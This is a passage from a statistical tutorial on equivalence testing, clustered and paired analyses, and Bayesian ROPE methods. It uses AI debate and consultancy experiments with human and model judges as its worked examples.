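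This protection covers one comparison between debate and one baseline. Someone who compares the two on four tasks and claims equivalence wherever the tests pass has four chances of making a false claim. If the true gain were exactly at the bound on every task, and the tasks were independent and precisely measured, the chance of at least one false claim would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. With 20 tasks it would be 64%, a figure Patra and Jha give for ordinary significance tests.

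The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the error rate by the number of comparisons. With four tasks, each test has to pass at 1.25%, and the matching 97.5% interval extends 2.24 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.645. Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection. The researcher sorts the comparisons by p-value and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first failure. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* applies Holm's method within each family of tests the researchers declared.

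Researchers need to correct for multiple comparisons if they plan to claim that debate and consultancy are equivalent on whichever of the four tasks pass. They don't need a correction if they will claim equivalence on all four tasks, and only if all four comparisons pass, for the same reason that the two one-sided tests in TOST don't need one. The same rule applies when a study compares debate with consultancy, with unassisted judging and with the judges' own earlier answers.

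### "No more accurate" and "equally accurate"

People who say that debate "does not help" usually mean that judges are no more accurate with debate than with the baseline. That claim would still be true if debate made judges much worse, so testing it requires only the upper half of TOST. This half is a non-superiority test, which can show that any gain from debate is smaller than U. The claim that debate and consultancy are equally accurate is stronger and requires both halves.

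In the GPT-4 data, the non-superiority test passes at a bound of 10 points (p = 0.03), which supports the claim that any gain from GPT-4 debates was below 10 points. The non-inferiority test, which checks whether any loss was below 10 points, fails, so the data do not show that the two methods are equivalent within 10 points. The first test may be enough for a developer deciding whether to adopt debate, but a developer who already uses it needs the second.

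Researchers who planned a full TOST may still report the one-sided test that passed. The true gain cannot be both below −10 and above +10, so at most one of the two one-sided claims can be false, and the risk of making a false one remains 5%. But passing one test does not justify a claim of equality. Some software requires two bounds. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* suggests setting the unwanted bound so far out that its test always passes. For judge accuracy, a bound of −100 points is far enough.

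The non-superiority test passes with the bound fixed at 10 points, but that figure is the measured gain for human experts and is itself uncertain. In a direct comparison, the human gain is about 12 points larger than the GPT-4 gain, with a standard error of 8.3 points (p = 0.15). The experiment therefore does not establish that debate helps less with GPT-4 than with people. It also does not show how debate would work with better AI debaters, since GPT-4 argued and quoted poorly in both arms. With a bound of 5 points, even the non-superiority test fails (p = 0.13).

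### A null result made up of losses

Reading a one-sided result as evidence of equal accuracy is most harmful when debate has made judges worse. In an experiment published in early 2026, Elasky and Nakasako used AI models as both debaters and judges on programming tasks and the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark. A stronger model proposed solutions and a weaker one judged them. In half of the comparisons, the judge saw two proposed solutions, which could both be right or both be wrong because nobody had assigned the sides.

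Elasky and Nakasako describe their main result as "a null" because debate did not meaningfully improve judge accuracy over the matching form of consultancy. Of 16 comparisons, however, debate did worse in 11, tied in four and did better in one. Judges were significantly less accurate with debate in six of the eight comparisons that had two proposed solutions. On programming tasks where both solutions were wrong, judges from the GPT-5 family were right 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% of the time after debate. Elasky and Nakasako think the judges saw two confident opponents answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them must be right.

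The headline is mostly sound as a claim of non-superiority. A significant loss always passes a non-superiority test, because a 95% interval entirely below zero is also below any positive bound. The exception is the one comparison that debate won, by 80.1% to 75.0%, where a gain of 5 points is plainly possible. The headline is wrong as a claim of equality, and a reader who took "null" to mean equality would think it harmless to replace consultancy with debate. Elasky and Nakasako report the losses openly, so the problem is the label "null". They also write that the remaining two comparisons with two solutions "show no effect", which a non-significant test cannot establish.

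The losses may reflect this form of debate more than debate in general. In June the same researchers, now with a third, published new experiments in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). They explain that they dropped the format with two proposers because the debaters had no incentive to engage with each other, and the programming benchmark because too many of its answer labels were wrong. In the new format, one model proposes a solution and a critic decides whether to agree with it. The baseline is open consultancy.

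In a reply to a reader, Elasky and colleagues give the accuracy gain and its 95% interval for eight combinations of task and models. Three of the gains are not significant (+0.6, +1.3 and +1.5 points). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* had already described the first two, both on programming tasks, as "null effects" based on a related score. All three pass an equivalence test with bounds of ±5 points. The largest of their p-values, estimated from the interval widths, is about 0.001, which remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for all eight comparisons. These null claims therefore hold, at least for accuracy and at that bound. The evidence is stronger than in the GPT-4 comparison mostly because the samples are larger, with between 700 and 1,000 questions per comparison that the judge answered in both formats.

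### A sentence for each outcome

Researchers should run both an ordinary significance test and TOST, because the two test different hypotheses. Some run TOST only if the ordinary test is non-significant. In *Equivalence Testing and Practical Significance Testing for Economics*, Fitzgerald (2025) objects that almost any difference is significant in a large study, so researchers who follow this rule would never find out that a significant difference is trivial.

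The first four rows of the table come from the eight comparisons by Elasky and colleagues, and the last is the GPT-4 result from Michael and colleagues. The equivalence bounds are ±5 points throughout.

| Gain and 95% interval (points) | Ordinary test | TOST | A correct sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 (−2.2 to +3.4) | Not significant | Passes | "Any effect of debate on accuracy was smaller than 5 points in either direction." |
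| +2.5 (+1.0 to +4.1) | Significant | Passes | "Debate raised accuracy, but by less than 5 points." |
| +5.0 (+1.8 to +8.1) | Significant | Fails | "Debate raised accuracy. The gain could be smaller or larger than 5 points." |
| +7.6 (+5.2 to +9.7) | Significant | Fails | "Debate raised accuracy by more than 5 points." |
| −2.1 (−14.6 to +10.4) | Not significant | Fails | "The result is inconclusive. It rules out neither a gain nor a loss of 5 points." |

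The same sentences work for significant losses, with the signs reversed. If an inconclusive result passes one of the two one-sided tests, the sentence should report what that test showed, as with the GPT-4 data at ±10: "Any gain from debate was smaller than 10 points, but we cannot rule out a loss of that size."

The third and fourth rows both fail TOST and show a significant gain, but only the fourth shows a gain that matters. Fitzgerald recommends separating such cases with three-sided testing, which tests whether the true difference is below the lower bound, between the bounds or above the upper bound. The test for the middle region is TOST at 5%. The two outer tests each run at 2.5%, because a true difference in the middle could be wrongly placed either too low or too high. A researcher can therefore conclude that the difference is within the bounds if the 90% interval lies entirely inside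 them, or outside if the 95% interval lies entirely beyond one of them. Even a larger estimate can be inconclusive. On ARC-AGI puzzles with two Claude Opus models, the gain was 10.9 points, but the interval began at +4.2, so the data do not show that the gain exceeds 5 points.

*Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* advises against writing that there is "no effect" or that two groups are "similar" or "comparable", even after a successful equivalence test. The bounds belong in the same sentence as the conclusion, including in the abstract, because "equivalent within 2 points" and "equivalent within 15 points" are different findings. A full report of the GPT-4 comparison might read: "Judges were right in 68 of 87 debates and 61 of 76 consultancies, a difference of −2.1 points (90% interval −12.6 to +8.4). This rules out a gain of 10 points from debate (p = 0.03) but not a loss of 10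 points (p = 0.11)."

The sentence should also name the measure, since a difference can be negligible on one and substantial on another. The 2.5-point gain in the second row comes from mathematics problems. For the same judgments, balanced accuracy rose by 6.3 points, with an interval from +3.2 to +9.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones. The proposers in these experiments were right more often than not, so one judge in the consultancy arm scored 60.8% by agreeing with everything, though its balanced accuracy was 50%, which is chance level. Debate mostly helped judges reject wrong solutions, which counts for more in balanced accuracy. The effect in the second row may therefore not be negligible for someone who wants to use debate to catch an AI's mistakes.

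Researchers may be reluctant to write "inconclusive" after months of work. Fitzgerald compares them to a doctor who can't yet tell whether a patient has a disease. The patient would rather have more tests than a confident answer the doctor can't yet support.

### Few wrong answers

The simple formula calculates the standard error from the observed accuracies, so the result can be far too small when judges make very few mistakes. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, the two best judges were right in all 36 debates they judged between them. The formula gives 1 × 0/36, a standard error of zero, even though 36 right answers don't prove that these judges never err. If both arms of an experiment had perfect scores, they would pass TOST however narrow the bounds and however few the judgments.

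Score methods avoid this by calculating the standard error from the accuracy under test instead of the accuracy observed. For a single accuracy, the result is Wilson's interval. With 36 right answers out of 36, the 90% version runs from 93% to 100%. Newcombe's method combines two such intervals into one for the difference. If a₁ and a₂ are the observed accuracies with debate and with the baseline, and l and u are the lower and upper Wilson limits for each, then

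lower limit = (a₁ − a₂) − √( (a₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − a₂)² )

upper limit = (a₁ − a₂) + √( (u₁ − a₁)² + (a₂ − l₂)² )

For the GPT-4 data, the 90% Wilson limits are 70.1% and 84.5% for debate and 71.8% and 86.7% for consultancy. These limits give a Newcombe interval for the difference of −12.4 to +8.5 points, compared with −12.6 to +8.4 from the simple formula. To calculate the p-values, the Farrington–Manning test finds, for each bound, the pair of accuracies that best fits the data while differing by exactly that bound, and uses that pair to calculate the standard error. The p-values are again 0.11 and 0.03.

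With 19 wrong answers in one arm and 15 in the other, the choice of method makes no practical difference. A cautious rule is to switch to a score method when either arm has fewer than about ten wrong answers or fewer than about ten right ones. Since statistical software includes score methods, researchers can also use them every time.

### Paired answers

All of these formulas assume two separate sets of judgments. Often the answers come in pairs instead. An AI judge can assess the same question once with a debate and once without, and a person can answer the same question before and after reading one. Only the pairs in which the two answers differ in correctness tell the researcher anything about the gain. If b questions out of n are right only with debate and c are right only without it, then

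accuracy gain = (b − c) / n

standard error = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

In the format with two proposed solutions, Elasky and Nakasako found that adding the debate changed 21% of the verdicts judges gave after seeing only the solutions, and that 76% of those changes made the verdict worse. In a hypothetical set of 100 questions with these proportions, 16 verdicts go from right to wrong and at most 5 go from wrong to right. If 5 do, accuracy falls by 11 points, with a standard error of 4.4 points. If a researcher treated the same answers as two unrelated groups, with accuracy falling from 80% to 69%, the standard error would be 6.1 points. Here, ignoring the pairing would make equivalence needlessly hard to establish.

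McNemar's test, which Elasky and Nakasako used, checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain. It can test only a gain of zero, so it cannot be used for either of the two tests in TOST. Tango's method extends it to any other gain, including the two equivalence bounds, and calculates the standard error under the gain being tested, as the Farrington–Manning test does for separate groups. Tango's method is most useful when few answers change. If no answers changed, the simple paired formula would give a standard error of zero, and researchers could again conclude equivalence from almost no data.

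A paired test requires the number of answers that changed in each direction (b and c), which can't be calculated from accuracy before and after alone. On 100 questions, a rise from 60% to 65% could mean that 5 answers became correct and none became incorrect, or that 30 became correct and 25 became incorrect. The standard error is 2.2 points in the first case and 7.4 in the second. If researchers publish b and c along with the two accuracies, others can test the result against their own bounds.

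## Allowing for judges and questions that recur

The standard errors for separate groups assume that every judgment comes from a different judge answering a different question. But human judges take time to recruit and train, so each usually judges many sessions, and a skilled judge is more likely to be right in all of them. A hard question lowers the accuracy of everyone who gets it, and a persuasive debater affects every session they argue in. Judgments that share a judge, question or debater are therefore correlated, and 100 of them hold less information than 100 independent ones. Ignoring this produces false gains in an ordinary test and false claims of a negligible difference in an equivalence test.

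Michael and colleagues had 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges. For each story, usually two or three of them read the text and argued about it while the others judged, and nobody judged two questions about the same story. In the sessions with GPT-4 as the expert, there were only 1.16 debates per question and no question had more than one consultancy, so recurring judges matter more than recurring questions. GPT-4 was also the only expert in those sessions, and no statistical correction can extend the result to other models.

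### The design effect

When each judge serves in only one arm, the design effect shows how much the repetition inflates the variance of the accuracy gain:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of judgments per judge and ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same judge. ρ is 0 if all judges are equally skilled and 1 if every judge is either always right or always wrong. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect. Nugent and Kleinman (2021) show in *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* how strongly the design effect depends on m. With ρ = 0.01, it is only 1.09 for groups of 10 observations but about 2 for groups of 100.

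The GPT-4 comparison has 163 sessions, an average of 8.6 for each of the 19 participants. With an illustrative ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 7.6 × 0.05 = 1.38, so the standard error grows by 17%, from 6.4 to 7.5 points. The p-value of the test for a gain of 10 points rises from 0.03 to 0.053, so the test now just fails.

| ρ | Design effect | Standard error (points) | p, upper test at 10 points | Smallest gain ruled out (points) |
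|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 6.4 | 0.03 | 8.4 |
| 0.05 | 1.38 | 7.5 | 0.053 | 10.2 |
| 0.10 | 1.76 | 8.4 | 0.08 | 11.8 |
| 0.20 | 2.52 | 10.1 | 0.12 | 14.5 |

*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations of this kind between 0 and 0.20, so every row is plausible.

### Judges who serve in both arms

If each judge serves in one arm only, a difference in skill between the two groups of judges can look like an effect of debate. If the same judges serve in both, their general skill cancels out when the researcher subtracts one accuracy from the other. Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) give the formula in *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design*, which is about hospitals that switch from one treatment to another:

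design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ − mη

Now m is the number of judgments per judge in each arm, ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same judge in the same arm, and η is the correlation between two judgments by the same judge in different arms. If the 19 participants had split the GPT-4 sessions evenly, m would be 4.3. With ρ and η both 0.05, the design effect is 0.95, and the standard error is slightly smaller than if all the judgments were independent. If η is 0 instead, so that a judge's skill in one arm doesn't predict their skill in the other, the design effect is 1.16. Researchers planning trials have assumed that η is half of ρ or 0.8 of it.

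The real allocation was less tidy. Michael and colleagues explain in an appendix that people joined and left during the seven months of data collection, and that consultancies and AI debates came late. The appendix doesn't list how many sessions each judge had in each arm, though anyone could count them in the released data. When the researchers checked their main result with a model that allows for differences between judges, the p-value for human debate against human consultancy rose from 0.04 to 0.049.

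Estimates from the same model suggest that a ρ of 0.05 is too low for the GPT-4 sessions. On the log-odds scale, the variance in judges' skill common to all settings was only 0.2, with a further 0.6 specific to AI debates and 2.8 specific to AI consultancies. If these components are independent, they imply a ρ of about 0.12 in the debates and 0.30 in the consultancies. Most of the variation is specific to one arm, so using the same judges in both would remove little of it. With 19 judges sharing the sessions equally, the standard error would be about 8 points, and the upper test at 10 points would give p ≈ 0.07. The variance estimates are rough, because each judge had only about four sessions in each arm, but they are still a good reason not to rely on the earlier pass at 10 points.

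Michael and colleagues also checked whether outcomes were more alike within a story than across the dataset, and found little sign that they were. Most settings had fewer than two sessions per story, so the check could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### One difference per judge

The simplest remedy is to reduce each judge to one number. For every judge who served in both arms, the researcher subtracts baseline accuracy from accuracy with debate, then runs TOST on these differences:

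standard error = (standard deviation of the judges' differences) / √(number of judges)

The two test statistics have the same form as before, but the researcher compares them with a t distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of judges minus one. The critical value is 1.73 for 19 judges, 1.78 for 13 and 2.02 for 6, instead of the normal distribution's 1.645. If each judge served in only one arm, the researcher compares the two sets of judge accuracies with a two-sample t-test, whose degrees of freedom are the number of judges minus two.

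This needs no estimate of ρ, because the spread of the differences already reflects it. It also works with small numbers of groups. *Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome* (Thompson, Leyrat and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that the two-sample version keeps its intended error rate with as few as six groups.

The method has two weaknesses. It gives a judge with three sessions the same weight as one with forty, so the result describes the average judge rather than the average judgment, and it is imprecise when judges' session counts are very unequal. The method also ignores recurring questions. If all the judges saw the same 20 questions, and debate happened to suit those 20, the judges' differences would be similar and the standard error would be too small for any claim about questions in general.

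### Judges and questions in one model

A mixed-effects logistic model can allow for both at once. It describes the log odds of a correct answer as a sum:

log odds = intercept + effect of debate + judge's skill + judge's own response to debate + question's difficulty

The first two terms are fixed numbers. The model treats the other three as random draws and estimates how widely each varies. Statisticians call the judge and question effects crossed, because a judge meets many questions and a question can go to many judges. According to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), models of this kind control false positives best when both people and test items recur. The judge's own response to debate is the term that researchers are most tempted to drop. Without it, the model assumes that debate helps every judge equally, and the standard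 error is too small if it doesn't. When the same questions appear in both arms, a similar term can allow debate to suit some questions better than others. Brysbaert and Debeer (2025) have written a tutorial for comparisons between two conditions, *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*

Researchers have already run equivalence tests on such models. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can tell when a photograph has been altered to fool an image classifier. Each of 346 participants rated 50 real and 50 altered images, drawn at random, on a scale from −2 to +2. The procedure fits a mixed model, then uses the estimated difference and its degrees of freedom to run TOST with bounds of ±0.2. The tests did not establish equivalence between real and altered images for any of the six alteration methods.

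Radiology studies have the same structure, with several readers interpreting the same set of scans. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* treats readers and cases as random effects and analyses accuracy with mixed models. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tests non-inferiority against a margin of 5 percentage points fixed in advance, and groups readings by the pair of readers who made them. Debate researchers could use either analysis almost unchanged.

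### From log odds to percentage points

The model's coefficient for debate is a difference in log odds, while the equivalence bounds are usually in points. The obvious conversion is to set the random effects to zero and calculate the two accuracies. This gives the accuracy of a judge of average skill, which is not the average accuracy of all judges. Accuracy cannot go above 100%, so weak judges pull the average down further than strong judges pull it up. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015) explain in *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model* that the correct method is to average over the whole distribution of random effects. A good approximation is

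average accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−x / √(1 + 0.346σ²)))

where x is the log odds for a judge of average skill and σ² is the total variance of the random effects.

In the model that Michael and colleagues fitted to the GPT-4 data, x is 1.8 for consultancy and 1.3 for debate. The obvious conversion, which sets the random effects to zero, gives accuracies of 85.8% for consultancy and 78.6% for debate. That is a loss of 7.2 points from debate, more than three times the observed loss of 2.1. Including the variance of the random effects, with σ² at 3.0 for consultancy and 0.8 for debate, gives accuracies of 77.9% and 76.0%, a loss of 2.0 points.

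The 90% interval also needs to be converted to points. One way is to draw several thousand sets of coefficients from their estimated sampling distribution, convert each set to a difference in points, and take the 5th and 95th percentiles. A researcher who instead converts the bound to the log-odds scale has to make it larger. At 78% accuracy, a gain of 5 points is an odds ratio of 1.38 for judges as a group, but 1.44 in the model if σ² is 0.8 in both arms.

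### Resampling judges and questions

The cluster bootstrap avoids log odds. If an experiment has 19 judges, the researcher draws 19 at random with replacement, keeps all the judgments of each judge drawn, and calculates the accuracy gain. After a few thousand repetitions, the researcher takes the 5th and 95th percentiles of the gains as a 90% interval and compares it with the bounds.

To allow for questions too, *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) resamples judges and questions separately. If a judge is drawn twice and a question three times, that judge's answer to that question counts six times. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) cites a proof that no resampling method gives exactly the right variance for crossed effects. The pigeonhole bootstrap tends to overestimate it. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) finds that in the worst case,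 when neither judges nor questions differ at all, the estimated variance is about three times the true value, which makes the interval about 1.7 times as wide as it should be. The extra width makes equivalence harder to show, but it doesn't create false claims of equivalence. A researcher can correct the estimate by also running a bootstrap that resamples single judgments and subtracting twice its variance from the first.

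### What fails with few judges

Most software relies on approximations that work well with many judges. A bootstrap from six judges gives an interval about a quarter narrower than the matching t interval, and with 13 judges it is about a tenth narrower. Mixed models have a similar problem. In Nugent and Kleinman's simulated trials with continuous outcomes, likelihood-ratio tests, which compare how well the model fits with and without the treatment, gave too many false positives with 20 groups of 50 observations, even when ρ was 0.01 or 0.02. Tests that based their degrees of freedom on the number of observations instead of groups also did badly. With few judges, a model may even estimate the variation between them as zero, and its standard error is then no better than one that ignores the judges.

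For right-or-wrong outcomes and up to 30 groups, Thompson and colleagues recommend either an unweighted analysis of one summary per group or a mixed model fitted by restricted pseudo-likelihood, which reduces bias in the estimated variation. In both cases, the degrees of freedom should be based on the number of groups. Medical researchers often skip this step. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* reviewed 100 trials, of which 37% had fewer than 20 groups, and none of those that used mixed models reported a small-sample correction.

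No correction helps when the only judge is one AI model. The researcher can generalise to new questions, but not to other judges.

### The two-turn debate study

A well-known negative result on debate comes from an experiment with about a dozen judges. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) followed up an earlier study that had used a single round of arguments. They took existing arguments for a right and a wrong answer to each question and hired professional writers to rebut them. Writers earned a bonus for each judge who chose the answer they defended, and a larger bonus if that answer was wrong.

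The researchers hired 32 judges, ran a pilot and kept the best 16. Judges had up to five minutes per judgment and could read the story and extracts chosen to support each answer. In one condition they also saw the arguments. They answered after the opening arguments and again after the rebuttals, and they could abstain. Under the "simple" incentive, a judge who was less than 60% sure did better by abstaining. The researchers later raised this threshold to 75%.

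| Incentive and stage | Correct without arguments | Correct with arguments | Difference (points) | Difference without abstentions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, opening arguments | 74.8% | 72.8% | −2.0 | −3.3 |
| Simple, rebuttals | 74.8% | 72.2% | −2.6 | −3.3 |
| Higher threshold, opening arguments | 63.3% | 60.6% | −2.7 | −0.2 |
| Higher threshold, rebuttals | 66.7% | 64.7% | −2.0 | 0.0 |

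Parrish and colleagues analysed the results with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares the average effect of each condition with how much that effect varies from judge to judge. Leaving out abstentions, they found no significant effect of arguments, stage or incentive on accuracy. They concluded that people "perform similarly" with and without arguments and that debate "is not a helpful format" for such questions. Michael and colleagues later suggested that the judges may have learned enough from skimming the story that they paid little attention to the arguments.

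The analysis allows for recurring judges but not for recurring questions. In a separate test on the full confidence scale, the effect of the incentive was F(1,12) = 13.2. When a test compares two conditions within the same people, the second number in brackets is the number of people minus one, so the analysis included 13 of the 16 judges.

Testing the conclusion requires the standard deviation of the 13 judges' individual differences, which the researchers don't report. Suppose it was 10 points for the judgments after rebuttals under the simple incentive. The standard error is then 10/√13 = 2.8 points, and the 90% interval runs from −7.5 to +2.3. With bounds of ±5 points, the upper test passes (p = 0.009) and the lower test fails (p = 0.20). The data would support the claim that debate did not raise accuracy by 5 points, but not the claim that "people perform similarly".

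A standard deviation of 10 points is a reasonable guess. The researchers assumed 200 responses per judge when calculating pay. If a judge split these evenly, there would be 50 at each stage with arguments and 50 without. Chance alone would then produce a standard deviation of about 9 points, even if arguments affected every judge in the same way. The upper test passes for any standard deviation below 15.4 points, so the claim that debate didn't help by as much as 5 points probably holds for these questions. Full equivalence requires a standard deviation below 4.9 points. Chance alone would produce a larger one unless each judge had answered at least about 165 questions per condition.

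The F value for the arguments would have resolved much of this. For two conditions, F is the square of the ratio of the average difference to its standard error, so the average difference and F are enough to work out the standard error and run the test.

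## Bayesian alternatives: the region of practical equivalence and Bayes factors

For the GPT-4 comparison, TOST gave p = 0.11 with bounds of ±10 points. Someone deciding whether to pay for debate would probably rather know the probability that the difference is large enough to matter. Bayesian methods can calculate this probability, but only if researchers first state how plausible each possible difference was before the experiment.

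### Prior, posterior and highest-density interval

A prior distribution assigns probabilities to the possible values of an unknown quantity before the experiment. Bayes' rule multiplies each value's prior probability by the probability of the observed data if that value were true, then rescales the products to add up to 1. This gives the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is given the data.

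The posterior for an accuracy is easy to calculate when the prior is a Beta distribution. Beta(1, 1) is flat, so it treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. If judges then give k right answers and w wrong ones, the posterior is Beta(1 + k, 1 + w). With GPT-4 as the expert, judges were right in 68 of 87 debates and 61 of 76 consultancies, so the posteriors are Beta(69, 20) and Beta(62, 16). Their averages are 77.5% and 79.5%, slightly closer to 50% than the observed accuracies, because the flat prior has the same effect as adding one right and one wrong answer to each arm.

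The accuracy gain is the difference between the two, and the easiest way to find its posterior is by simulation. In the statistical language R, this takes three lines:

```
gain <- rbeta(100000, 69, 20) - rbeta(100000, 62, 16)
mean(abs(gain) < 0.10)
mean(gain < 0.10)
```

The first line draws 100,000 plausible values of each accuracy and subtracts one set from the other. The second line gives the share of differences that fall between −10 and +10 points, about 87%, and the third gives the share below +10, about 97%. With this many draws, the random error in these percentages is about a tenth of a point.

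The 95% highest-density interval (HDI) is the shortest interval that contains 95% of the posterior. Every value inside it has a higher probability density than any value outside. To find it, a researcher sorts the simulated differences, measures the distance from the 1st to the 95,000th, from the 2nd to the 95,001st and so on, and keeps the shortest interval. For GPT-4, the HDI runs from about −14 to +10 points. The ordinary 95% confidence interval is almost identical, at −14.6 to +10.4, but only the HDI can be interpreted as having a 95% probability of containing the true gain, provided the flat priors and the model are reasonable.

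### Kruschke's rule

John Kruschke's *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values in Bayesian Estimation* (2018) gives a decision rule based on this interval. The researcher chooses a region of practical equivalence (ROPE) with the same limits as the equivalence bounds. The researcher accepts that the difference is practically zero if the whole 95% HDI lies inside the ROPE, rejects practical equivalence if the whole HDI lies outside it, and otherwise withholds judgment.

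With a ROPE of ±10 points, the GPT-4 interval extends past the lower limit, so the result is undecided. Accepting equivalence under this rule would require a ROPE of about ±14.5 points. TOST shows equivalence at ±13 because it uses a 90% interval. With flat priors, Kruschke's rule is roughly as strict as TOST with each test at 2.5%, and a researcher who wants the usual 5% can use a 90% HDI instead.

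The three verdicts do not require Bayesian methods. *REACT to NHST* (Izbicki, Cabezas and colleagues, 2023) applies the same rule to an ordinary confidence interval, which needs no prior.

A less obvious problem is that the HDI depends on the scale of measurement. Etz, Chávez De la Peña and colleagues (2024), in *The HDI+ROPE decision rule is logically incoherent but we can fix it*, give the example of a hamster that judges correctly whether cheese is safe to eat 32 times out of 47. Its owners count a success rate between 47% and 53% as guessing, so that range is the ROPE. On the probability scale the HDI runs from 54.2% to 80.0%, so the rule rejects guessing. With the same data and prior, and the same ROPE converted to odds, the HDI runs from 1.02 to 3.61. This overlaps the ROPE, which ends at 1.13, so the rule withholds judgment.

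Debate researchers can easily run into this, because a logistic model can express the effect of debate in log odds or as an odds ratio. Changing the scale can turn acceptance or rejection into an undecided result, but it can never turn acceptance into rejection. Etz and colleagues suggest using an interval that leaves out 2.5% of the posterior at each end, which leads to the same decision on either scale. For the GPT-4 gain, the posterior is nearly symmetrical, so the two kinds of interval are practically the same.

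### The probability inside the region

Instead of using the interval, researchers can also report the proportion of the posterior that lies inside the ROPE. The table shows this proportion for the GPT-4 data with flat priors.

| ROPE (points) | Probability of a larger loss | Probability inside the ROPE | Probability of a larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 | 32% | 55% | 14% |
| ±8 | 17% | 77% | 6% |
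| ±10 | 10% | 87% | 3% |
| ±13 | 4% | 95% | 1% |

*Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding.*

The outer columns nearly match the p-values of the two one-sided tests, which were 0.11 and 0.03 at ±10. This usually happens when the prior is flat and the sample is not tiny. The TOST p-value is the larger of these two p-values, whereas the probability inside the ROPE excludes both tails. Claiming equivalence when this probability reaches 95% therefore usually leads to the same conclusion as TOST, or a slightly more cautious one.

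Posterior probabilities also give more information than a three-way verdict. Etz and colleagues reanalysed a trial of a school programme to reduce cannabis use, with odds ratios between 0.9 and 1.1 treated as negligible. After 36 months the HDI ran from 0.12 to 0.99, which partly overlapped the ROPE, so the result was inconclusive under Kruschke's rule. But the probability of a negligible effect was only 4%, and the probability of a larger reduction was 93%.

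Kruschke prefers the HDI because, with a very lopsided posterior, 95% of the probability can lie inside the ROPE while some of the values with the highest density lie outside it. But which values have the highest density depends on the scale, as the hamster example shows. For judge accuracy, the probability inside the ROPE is the better figure to report. The related probability that any gain is below the upper bound is the Bayesian version of the non-superiority test. In the GPT-4 data, it is 97% for an upper bound of 10 points and 86% for a bound of 5.

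### What a different prior does

Flat priors on the two accuracies imply a strong view about the gain, even though they sound neutral. Under these priors, 20% accuracy with debate and 90% with consultancy is as plausible as 78% and 80%. The prior probability of a difference of less than 10 points is therefore only 19%, a figure few people who study debate would agree with.

A sceptical prior assumes that large effects are unlikely. One example is a normal distribution for the gain, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. To combine it with the data, one weights the prior average and the observed gain by the inverse of their variances:

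posterior average = (0/5² − 2.1/6.36²) / (1/5² + 1/6.36²) = −0.8 points

posterior standard deviation = 1/√(1/5² + 1/6.36²) = 3.9 points

Another prior could come from Michael and colleagues' sessions with human experts, where judge accuracy was 10 points higher in debate than in consultancy, with a standard error of about 5.4. The last row of the table keeps the flat priors but allows for differences between judges.

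| Prior | Probability inside ±10 before the data | 95% interval afterwards (points) | Probability inside ±10 | Probability below +10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat for each accuracy | 19% | −14 to +10 | 87% | 97% |
| Sceptical, 0 ± 5 | 95% | −8.5 to +6.9 | 99% | Over 99% |
| From human experts, 10 ± 5.4 | 50% | −3.1 to +13.0 | 89% | 89% |
| Flat, with differences between judges | 19% | −18 to +14 | 77% | 93% |

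*The last three rows use normal approximations.*

With the sceptical prior, Kruschke's rule accepts equivalence at ±10 points. But the prior's 95% interval runs from −9.8 to +9.8, so a researcher could have accepted equivalence before anyone judged a session. People regard a sceptical prior as cautious in a drug trial because it makes a benefit harder to claim, but in an equivalence analysis it makes the researcher's own claim easier. For equivalence, the cautious choice is a prior that gives gains that matter a fair chance, such as the one based on human experts. With that prior, there is still an 11% chance that GPT-4 debates give a gain of more than 10 points.

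The last row represents a hierarchical model, the Bayesian form of a mixed-effects model. Its figures use a standard error of 8 points, roughly what the variance estimates of Michael and colleagues imply. The probability of a negligible difference falls from 87% to 77%, a larger change than switching from the flat prior to the human-expert prior produces.

Bayesian hierarchical models are especially useful when there are few judges, because an ordinary mixed model may then estimate the variation between judges as zero. A Bayesian model averages over every plausible amount of variation, so its interval allows for possible large differences between judges. But the model also needs a prior for the amount of variation. With 19 judges and about four sessions per judge in each arm, this prior can noticeably affect the width of the interval, so researchers should try more than one.

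Combining the sceptical prior with the standard error of 8 points still gives a 98% probability inside ±10. Readers of such an analysis should therefore ask for the prior probability inside the ROPE as well as the posterior. If the prior probability is already close to 95%, the experiment has contributed very little to the conclusion.

### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor measures how far the data should change the relative plausibility of two hypotheses:

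posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

In *baymedr*, Linde and van Ravenzwaaij (2019) describe software for calculating Bayes factors in clinical trials. In one example, multiplying prior odds of 2 to 1 by a Bayes factor of 24 gives posterior odds of 48 to 1. They quote a common scale on which a factor between 3 and 20 is "positive" evidence and one between 20 and 150 is "strong". The software assumes a continuous outcome, so it isn't suited to right-or-wrong answers, but researchers can calculate the factor themselves.

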